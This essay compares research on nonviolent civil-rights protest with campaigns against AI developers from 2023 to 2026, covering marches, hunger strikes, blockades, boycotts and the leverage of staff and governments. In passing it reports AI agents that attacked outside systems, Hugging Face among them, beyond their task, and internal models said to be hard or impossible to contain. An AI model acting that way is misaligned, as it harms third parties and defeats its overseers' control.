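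Garrow doubted that Birmingham produced the civil rights bill. He counted 17 sympathetic speeches in Congress about Birmingham, against nearly 200 about Selma two years later, and suggested that Black rioting and the lack of a single clear goal had weakened Birmingham's effect. Fairclough replied that most members of Congress in 1963 thought civil rights would lose them votes, and that the bill came from the executive branch anyway. The timing supports Fairclough, since Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, began drafting the bill on 17 May, a week after the Birmingham agreement. Black violence may even have helped to persuade the Kennedys, who feared more of it.

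White voters seem to have reacted to violence differently. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that Democratic presidential candidates won 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote in counties near nonviolent protests. Nonviolent protests also drew press coverage of civil rights, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and disorder.

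Wasow used rainfall to test whether riots caused white voters to move right. Riots broke out in many cities after King's murder in April 1968, but fewer people riot in heavy rain. Since rainfall doesn't depend on a place's politics, he could compare places where it discouraged rioting with places where it did not. He estimated that the riots moved white voters between 1.5 and 7.9 percentage points towards the Republicans, probably enough to give Richard Nixon that November's presidential election.

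The method works only if April's rain affected the election solely through rioting. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2025), Jonathan Mellon collected almost two hundred other variables that researchers had linked to the weather, any of which might bias such a study's estimate. In *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found, in contrast to Wasow, that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the city's 1992 riot. Their study covered one heavily Democratic city, so it does not refute Wasow's national estimate, but riots evidently do not always move voters to the right.

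### Campaigns against governments

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied nonviolence against harder opponents. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan thought nonviolent campaigns did better mainly because more people can join them, including people with friends and relatives in the army or the civil service. If soldiers and officials then stop obeying, the campaign can win by nonviolent coercion in Sharp's narrow sense.

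But leaders may choose nonviolence where they already expect to win, which would make it look more effective than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for this, but researchers can't randomly assign tactics to campaigns. Many campaigns also include both peaceful marches and riots, and researchers have to decide how to classify them. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* that both riots and peaceful protests were associated with political liberalisation in undemocratic countries. So stone-throwing by some participants may contribute to the success of a mainly nonviolent campaign.

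Nonviolent campaigns have also become less likely to succeed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of a country's population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Chenoweth also thought that rulers had learned how to defeat nonviolent campaigns, and that the campaigns had come to rely too heavily on street demonstrations, which are quicker to organise than strikes but put less pressure on a government.

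Activists often quote a related finding, that no government had survived a campaign whose peak participation reached 3.5 per cent of the population. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain's uprising of 2011. The figure describes past attempts to remove governments. A company could give in to protesters and stay in business, and it could lose far more than 3.5 per cent of its customers by refusing.

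### Niebuhr's predictions against the results

Niebuhr predicted in 1932 that Black boycotts of stores would have "some measure of success", and the results from Birmingham and the sit-in cities fit that modest prediction. He was also right that white goodwill without pressure would leave segregation in place. In the late 1940s, progressive white businessmen in Birmingham sponsored a private committee of both races. By the early 1950s its quiet negotiations had produced a day-care centre for Black children and a public golf course for Black players, according to The Nation's *Rethinking the Movement*. These were real improvements, but the city remained segregated.

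Wasow's results partly support another of Niebuhr's expectations, that nonviolence would make it harder for rulers to present their own interests as public order. Niebuhr also hoped it would leave less bitterness. *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (Soumyajit Mazumder, 2018) found less racial resentment decades later among white people in counties that had seen civil rights protests. The protests may have changed minds, or they may have happened where white people were already more open to change. Niebuhr's proposal that Black Americans refuse to pay taxes remains untested, because no large campaign in the South tried it.

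Collective egoism, the claim that groups are more selfish than their members, is much harder to test with evidence of this kind. Birmingham's merchants behaved as the cost model predicts, but a selfish individual in the same financial position would have done the same. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare how groups and individuals respond to the same demand at the same cost, for instance in stores run by a board and stores run by a single owner. Biggs and Andrews recorded whether a city's lunch counters had desegregated, but not who made the decision.

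## Protests against AI developers from 2023 to 2026

The students who sat in at Southern lunch counters took up seats that the stores needed for paying customers. Most people who have protested against AI developers since 2023 have marched and held rallies without obstructing the companies' business in this way. A handful have fasted outside company offices, and others have blocked the doors until police removed them.

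Protesters who call for a pause want developers to stop building more capable models because they fear that someone will soon build one that people cannot control. Many worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, since progress might then become too fast for anyone to supervise. The developers admit some of this danger. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war (Morgan, 2026). When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). The protesters argue that companies should stop until they know how to make such systems safe.

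### Groups that obey the law and groups that break it

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Its name was inspired by an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published that March. Goldman (2026) notes in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI has local chapters in several countries and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, run by the biologist Holly Elmore. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires volunteers to obey the law. Elmore describes her group's work as "democratic change through democratic means".

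Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI, but Elmore says she "kicked them out" because they favoured civil disobedience. In 2024 they started Stop AI in San Francisco. The group breaks the law openly and demands a permanent international ban, rather than a pause, on AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks.

Neither founder stayed with Stop AI for long. According to Morgan, Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Stop AI later said it had removed both men that year. Reichstadter therefore held his best-known protest, a hunger strike in September 2025, independently of Stop AI, although reporters often still introduce him as its cofounder.

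PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence and disagree only about whether protesters may break the law. The disagreement affects how much pressure each group can apply, because PauseAI's volunteers can march, lobby and ask people to stop buying a product, but they cannot block a company's entrance.

A third campaign, Stop the AI Race, asks each developer to promise to pause if its rivals do too. This is easier to grant than an immediate halt, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to competitors. Store managers in Austin gave a similar reason in 1960 when they refused to desegregate unless other stores joined them.

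### Marches and rallies

Two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. One was Joseph Miller, now the group's director. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports his account of the protest.

On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to the offices of Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026). They asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group more concerned with the harm existing AI products do. PauseAI UK called it the largest protest yet to focus on AI. Afterwards the marchers held a discussion modelled on a citizens' assembly.

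Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already said he would support a pause in principle, and the marchers wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same. Campaigners could quote such a statement whenever a company claimed that nobody in the industry wanted to stop, but it would not oblige anyone to stop. Hassabis could keep his word and continue training models as long as one major rival refused to pause.

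Stop the AI Race held a protest in San Francisco in March, and Stop AI took part even though it wants a permanent ban. The campaign was still drawing small crowds on 17 September, when Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a large technology conference.

Interest rose suddenly in Britain that month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", and newspapers were reporting that AI agents had hacked companies. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Its supporters demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September.

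The next large American protest had a broader set of organisers. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". It wanted AI development to stop until the public and Congress could set rules. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race among its partners. People rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses, and about two dozen came to OpenAI's San Francisco office (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026).

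The October walkout was a set of rallies held during working hours, and its organisers hoped to influence Congress. Despite the name, it was not a strike, because a student who leaves a lecture in Florida deprives OpenAI of nothing.

PauseAI UK held its biggest march on 21 November. Around a thousand people, most of them young, walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to call for an international treaty halting the training of the most advanced models. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports that one marcher compared the proposal to the worldwide ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The crowd was about three times the size of February's, but at most a twentieth of the number who had signed up in September. Police in Birmingham arrested more than twice as many people in five weeks of 1963 as took part in the march.

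Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds of people followed much the same route behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug organised this "March Against the Machines" with more than thirty other groups, including Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK and the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

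Some placards on 5 December called for stopping AI, but the organisers asked for regulation. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) lists their complaints as environmental damage, copyright violations, lost jobs and disinformation. A graphic artist who wants payment for the use of her drawings may have no objection to more capable models. So campaigners cannot fairly count everyone on the march as supporting a pause, although larger coalitions may still help them reach politicians.

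None of these marches coerced a developer. The marchers took away no customers or workers, and there is no sign that they kept anyone from using an office for long. They made requests and showed how many people supported them. In London, they walked to company offices in February, but by the autumn they were appealing mainly to the prime minister, who could compel the companies.

The British government has said that developers of the most powerful AI models need binding controls, but in October 2026 the House of Commons Library reported that Britain still had no law specifically regulating AI, according to CiudadCCS.

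### Hunger strikes

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters at the start of September 2025, sitting in a folding chair with a chalkboard. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and repair the harm they had already done. He fasted for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes.

A few days after Reichstadter began his hunger strike, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started one outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi made a narrower demand than Reichstadter, asking Hassabis to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Both London strikers stopped before Reichstadter did.

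Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered the strikes, but Morgan reports that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded. Hassabis later supported a pause in principle, which fell short of a commitment to pause but came close to part of what Trazzi had asked for. There is no evidence that the strike influenced him, and he had been free to ignore it.

Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. Callender's main demand is that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, describes several others:

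- Anthropic could stop developing and training AI altogether.
- It could spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- It could put a message on all its products under the title "AI might kill everyone".

Callender set eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). This gives Anthropic a choice of concessions, and the product warning would disrupt its business far less than a halt to development. Gandhi's campaigners likewise tried to leave their opponents an acceptable way to give in. But telling every customer that its industry might kill them would still be expensive for a company that has just sold shares to the public.

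A second person joined Callender on the second day of the fast. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with Callender around a table set with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked for comment. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Callender was still fasting on 2 December, the tenth day.

Callender has spoken openly about applying pressure. He said a strike of more than forty days would be "bad press for Anthropic" and named OpenAI as his next target (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). Reporters, not Callender, would produce the bad press, which raises the same difficulty for Nozick's analysis as Gandhi's fast. Even setting that aside, a demand that the target ignores is only attempted coercion, and none of the hunger strikers has yet obtained what he demanded.

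Gandhi's opponents had to believe that he would die. Callender, by contrast, has announced that he will stop if his health falls below limits he has set, or if he finds a better use for his time. These precautions are sensible, but by announcing them he has also shown Anthropic that it can probably wait. The company also faces nothing like the reprisals that Ambedkar feared.

### Blockades, arrests and trials

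Stop AI has blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices several times and has chained office doors shut. These are the movement's clearest cases of coercion, but they coerce employees, while the protesters' aim is to make the company stop training models. A chained door keeps an employee out whatever she believes about the risk of human extinction from AI. The company can call the police or have her work from home, so a blockade gives it little reason to stop.

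Reichstadter and another member were charged over protests at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025 and were still awaiting trial a year later. Stop AI hoped to use the case to reach the public. In November 2025 an investigator for the public defender walked on stage at an event in San Francisco and served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Stop AI announced that, for the first time, a jury "of normal people" would be asked about the threat of extinction from AI.

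Unlike a blockade, a trial gives a small group an audience that has to listen. If Stop AI's members can explain their fears in court, a few minutes of obstruction will have given them hours to try to persuade a jury. But a judge decides what evidence is relevant to a trespass charge, and may keep the jury from hearing much about superintelligence.

In early December 2025, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. King had also defied an injunction, but he broke a permit rule that officials were using to protect segregation. Reichstadter objects to what OpenAI does, not to the law of trespass.

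Protesters returned to Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading in the largest public offering on record. More than a hundred people came, including Coxon, and some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Police arrested about four, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Pho saw at least four people, including Reichstadter, in handcuffs for blocking the lobby doors. A police lieutenant said the four would be released with a ticket and a court date.

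The organisers chose a good day for publicity, as King's had chosen Easter. But Birmingham's merchants needed shoppers to come through their doors that week, whereas Anthropic could sell shares without its lobby, and trading went ahead. Police cleared the doors and then stood in front of them, so the obstruction lasted part of one day at most. By Aitchison's standard, it was probably closer to an inconvenience than to coercion.

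### Threats, an attack and what the groups said

The first breach of Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence was an attack on its own leader. In autumn 2025 the group's members elected Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction because he thought frightened people "just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat. In November he walked out of a meeting, returned to ask for access to the group's money, and hit Hall several times in the head when Hall refused. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

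Kirchner later apologised, and Stop AI expelled him. He then disappeared. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and that OpenAI then told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Members of Stop AI, however, told Morgan that one of them had called the police as a precaution and that nobody knew of a specific threat. Either way, Stop AI warned the authorities about its own cofounder and publicly repeated its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI condemned his actions and said it had no connection with him or Stop AI. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

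On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn the building down. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

He had used both groups' online forums, however. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and posted nothing more.

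Neither reply shows that the groups could have known what he would allegedly do. Still, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised them, argues they share some responsibility. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but thinks young and anxious followers can become radicalised when prominent people keep telling them extinction is imminent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against treating campaigners for a pause as extremists. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

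Denying membership is not a good enough answer to Weiss-Blatt's worry, which some people in the movement share. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, told activists to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. But campaigners who believe in the danger can hardly keep quiet about it, any more than doctors can stop warning about an epidemic because a patient might panic. They can be honest about their uncertainty and avoid giving dates they cannot defend.

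The attack made campaigning harder. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and when she landed, people were asking her about the firebombing. She called the attempt to connect her group with the attack a smear. Wasow found that violence by protesters had a similar effect on press coverage in the 1960s. The attack does not seem to have kept people away from later marches, since PauseAI UK had its highest turnout ever in November, but many other events in between could have affected that turnout.

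Some members of Stop AI grew anxious about being linked to the attack. But Valerie Sizemore, one of its five leaders, concluded that nonviolent organising had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". King had made a similar point in the *Letter*, and Fairclough thinks he did so partly to exploit white fear of violence. Sizemore's remark contains no implied threat, and a movement this small would gain little from one. The reports about Kirchner had already made OpenAI's employees take shelter, a greater effect than any blockade is known to have had, but they did not bring a pause closer.

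### What the protesters take from earlier movements

Stop AI says on its website that nonviolent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when a large enough group cooperates, without mentioning King or any particular campaign. The Montgomery boycott lasted more than a year, and British abolitionists campaigned for almost fifty. A group that thinks it has only a few years left would need to attract many participants and succeed unusually quickly.

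Reichstadter seems to have taken his main lesson from research on nonviolent campaigns. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and told people online that "civil resistance works", which is nearly the title of Chenoweth and Stephan's book. But that book studied mass campaigns against governments and occupiers, not small protests against companies.

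The groups have closer personal links to the climate movement than to the civil rights movement. Reichstadter had fasted over climate change in Miami, and members of Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring Stop AI. Irreplaceable is a partial exception, since leaders of civil rights organisations helped found it.

Even so, Stop AI has come close to some of King's ideas without naming him. Its last public event of 2025, a few weeks after Kirchner's disappearance, was a lantern vigil at San Francisco City Hall. A speaker asked attendees to pray for the people who work at AI companies, whose lives were "sacred and important too", an attitude King would have called agape. The group has also been trying to build a stronger internal culture, which resembles the training that King called self-purification.

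## What leverage the public, staff and governments have over AI developers

Noncooperation works only on someone who needs what the protesters withhold. Birmingham's merchants needed Black shoppers. An AI developer needs customers, skilled employees, data centres, investors' money and governments that let it operate. Several groups could therefore pressure it, but few people in them have asked for a pause.

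### Customers

The largest attempt to organise customers began in January 2026, when activists launched QuitGPT to persuade people to cancel ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They objected to political donations by OpenAI's leaders and to its government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February. The Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic, which wanted guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours.

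QuitGPT soon claimed 2.5 million supporters, a figure that included people who had only pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, according to Fox 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. App data is a better guide to what users did. Lee's (2026) *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* reported that American uninstalls rose 295 per cent in a day. But the number of Americans using the app each day was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier.

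The financial damage was smaller still. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, assumed that 10 million people left, probably far more than did. If one in twenty had been paying, OpenAI would have lost about $10 million a month, or 0.4 per cent of the $30 billion it hoped to take in that year. Losing the other nineteen might even have saved it money, because answering their questions uses computing power. OpenAI's revenue grew 18 per cent in the second quarter and almost 50 per cent in the third, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

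Yet OpenAI did make some concessions. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that the company was amending it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes new terms against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Lawyers questioned how enforceable these terms were, and they did not address autonomous weapons. OpenAI kept the contract, so it gave up little, and even a weak boycott might have hurt it more than conceding did. The concessions can't be credited to the boycott alone, because many of OpenAI's own employees had also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

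Many of the people who left ChatGPT in the QuitGPT boycott moved to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. By Lee's figures, Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in its app rose by about a quarter on each of two successive days. For someone who wants a pause, this was a problem, because the boycott moved money to another developer that was also racing to build more capable models. Birmingham's boycotters avoided that problem by staying away from all the segregated downtown stores at once.

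In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed something closer to Birmingham's approach. His *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) called for a public boycott of the whole technology on safety grounds. OpenAI's sales then stopped growing, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below the company's projections. Competition is a more likely cause than the boycott, because ChatGPT's share of the American market for AI apps had already fallen from 69 to 45 per cent in the year before QuitGPT took off.

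Individual consumers have less leverage over Anthropic because its biggest customers are companies, as Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) notes. Some of those companies were already reconsidering their AI spending, but because of disappointing savings rather than safety concerns. A large company that made its business conditional on safety would have far more influence than thousands of subscribers, but it would have to accept a worse product, or none, while its competitors kept using AI.

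### Employees

OpenAI's employees provided the clearest case of anyone coercing an AI developer. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days. The employees were almost unanimous, had another employer ready to take them, and stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed. Employees who want a pause lack these advantages. Their colleagues disagree with them, taking a job at a rival developer would defeat the purpose, and a pause would probably reduce the value of their shares.

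Staff can still speak in public, and people take them seriously because they have seen the technology and have something to lose. After Jacob Coxon resigned and issued a public warning in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and kept his job, said publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If Anthropic played down the danger to investors, a senior employee would be on public record contradicting it. The State of AI, an industry publication, thought this was awkward for the company as it prepared to sell shares, but investors bought them anyway.

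By November the doubts had spread. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were hard or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that to improve security it had already delayed the first stage of training a recent model.

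These employees have not refused to work, as far as anyone has reported. If enough of them did, they could achieve nonviolent coercion in Sharp's narrow sense, because a developer cannot train a model if its researchers refuse to. Refusing only to help release models would achieve much less, because the company would lose sales but could keep building stronger systems for its own use. One proposal under discussion at both companies is to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

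Employees also have influence before they are hired. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practices. He has an obvious reason to believe this, since it justifies his company's existence. The claim is still plausible for practices such as safety testing, which a company can adopt while remaining competitive, but less so for a pause, which would give ambitious researchers a reason to go elsewhere.

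This leverage may not last. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its own model wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company shipped, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Writing code is only part of the work, and people still decide what to build. But staff can't withhold work that AI has taken over, so a strike would put more pressure on a developer now than after it has automated its research.

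### Data centres and investors

AI developers need data centres for their computing power, and local governments can refuse to allow them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The company behind it then pursued the project outside the city. One town's refusal usually delays a developer and leaves it with a more expensive site.

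Widespread refusals of data centres would do more, and would have an advantage over QuitGPT, because a shortage of sites slows every developer that needs one. But most residents who oppose data centres worry about water, electricity bills or noise. A developer can meet those objections by paying for a power station or building in a less populated area, and keep training models.

Investors have little control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives a company owned by its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust can elect a majority of the directors. Shareholders who wanted a pause could sell their shares, but that would take no cash from the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the public offering.

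OpenAI is more exposed because it depends on funders to cover its losses, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those funders could demand a pause in return, but they have paid for growth. Investors may push Anthropic toward growth too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would value its shares less because it must legally balance shareholders' interests against humanity's long-term benefit.

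The members of Anthropic's trust are better targets for persuasion than its shareholders, since they have no financial stake in the company. A campaigner who convinced a handful of them would reach the people who choose most of the board. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule them.

### Governments

The American government has so far used its leverage most forcefully against safety limits. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on two restrictions that the company considered essential, and Anthropic still refused to drop them. The dispute was unresolved three months later. Losing the military as a customer did not visibly hurt Anthropic, whose revenue rose 144 per cent in the second quarter. The refusal also brought it many new users.

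Anthropic's refusal is some evidence against a crude version of collective egoism, because the company risked a serious loss and could not have known that customers would reward it. But rivals can weaken such a stand. OpenAI said it had obtained the same restrictions by other means, but by signing within hours it ensured that the Pentagon would still have an AI supplier. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, told Nolan that the companies could have "closed ranks" but instead let the administration play them off against one another.

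A legislature can stop every developer in the country on the same day, which no customer or employee can do. It may have to act even if the developers want to stop, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Protesters therefore have good reason to spend their time in Westminster and Washington, although a national law would not bind developers in other countries.

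### What a pause would cost one developer

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see the difference that rivals make. Suppose a developer takes in $60 billion a year, a little less than Anthropic's recent rate, and keeps 40 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. A boycott that reduces its annual revenue by 1 per cent costs it $240 million. Fifty researchers resign in protest, and replacing them costs $250 million. Guards and lawyers cost another $10 million. The disruption cost is then $500 million a year.

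The protesters want a one-year pause. This would save the developer $3 billion in training costs, but it would lose customers to anyone who kept releasing better models. Open-weight models would be a particular problem, because anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. The concession cost depends on who else stops:

| Who pauses | Revenue lost | Profit lost on those sales | Concession cost after savings |
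|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 50% | $12 billion | $9 billion |
| Its main rivals too, but not open-weight or foreign developers | 30% | $7.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Every serious competitor | 15% | $3.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

In the last case customers have nowhere better to go, and the developer loses only the extra sales that new models would have brought.

To get this developer to pause alone, the protesters would have to make their campaign eighteen times as costly to it as it is now. If every serious competitor paused too, the campaign would need to be only a fifth more costly. Campaigners can therefore gain far more by bringing the other developers into a joint pause than by blocking one company's doors more often.

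The concession cost may well be higher. A developer that has already committed to paying for computing power will not save the $3 billion by pausing, so even a joint pause will cost it $3.6 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. He also reads its filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, because it expects to lose to rivals otherwise. Elliot Callender has been fasting to stop that work.

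### Why a conditional pause is cheaper to promise than to carry out

A promise to pause if rivals do too costs nothing until they agree. If the developer in the example thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of that, the promise has an expected cost of 5 per cent of $0.6 billion, or $30 million, much less than the $500 million that protests are costing it. The developer would therefore do well to make the promise even if it did not want to pause.

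Anthropic made a promise of this kind in June 2026, three days after it began the process of selling shares. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* describes the company as prepared to slow or pause frontier development if other leading developers and governments accepted the same conditions. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai adds that Anthropic planned to bring together officials, scientists and competitors to discuss how this might work. But in November Amodei wrote that he still thought pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". If Anthropic considers the condition infeasible, it gives up very little by accepting it. Amodei did add that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

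Carrying out the promise would also be harder because the temptation to cheat is greatest when the agreement is working. A developer that secretly continues after the others stop can expect to win their customers. Developers would therefore need inspectors they all trusted. They would also have to agree on which companies count as rivals, since a developer that insisted on including every laboratory in China might never stop.

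Conditional promises can still be useful. If all the leading developers made the same promise on the same terms, each would have met part of the others' condition, and a government could set a date. Nashville's six stores were able to desegregate together because they agreed on the day among themselves. Campaigners who obtain a conditional promise should ask what evidence would show that its condition had been met, and who would judge.

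### What developers have conceded

No major developer has stopped training more capable models because protesters asked it to, but developers have made smaller concessions. These concessions provide a rough test of King's claim that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published in October, reports that six people from the nonprofit METR received it. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations, which OpenAI can ask to delay publication.

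Amodei's stated reasons for his proposals were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the company Hugging Face, that had nothing to do with their task. He did not cite protest, but his essay appeared only days after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's warning, so pressure from staff may have affected the timing. This concession looks mostly voluntary by the rule that a group is forced only when its opponents create the loss it wants to avoid. It was also a small concession, because evaluators can embarrass a company but do not stop it from training anything.

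Amodei's larger proposal was for developers to slow down together, which he said did not mean halting training. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, and other reporters noted that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A limit that binds everybody tends to protect whoever is ahead, so Anthropic might lose nothing by agreeing to a joint slowdown.

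The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The request came from the government, and the companies knew that it could legislate if they refused. Even so, an auditor's fee is tiny compared with what these companies spend on computing, and companies that had already let evaluators in were giving up little more.

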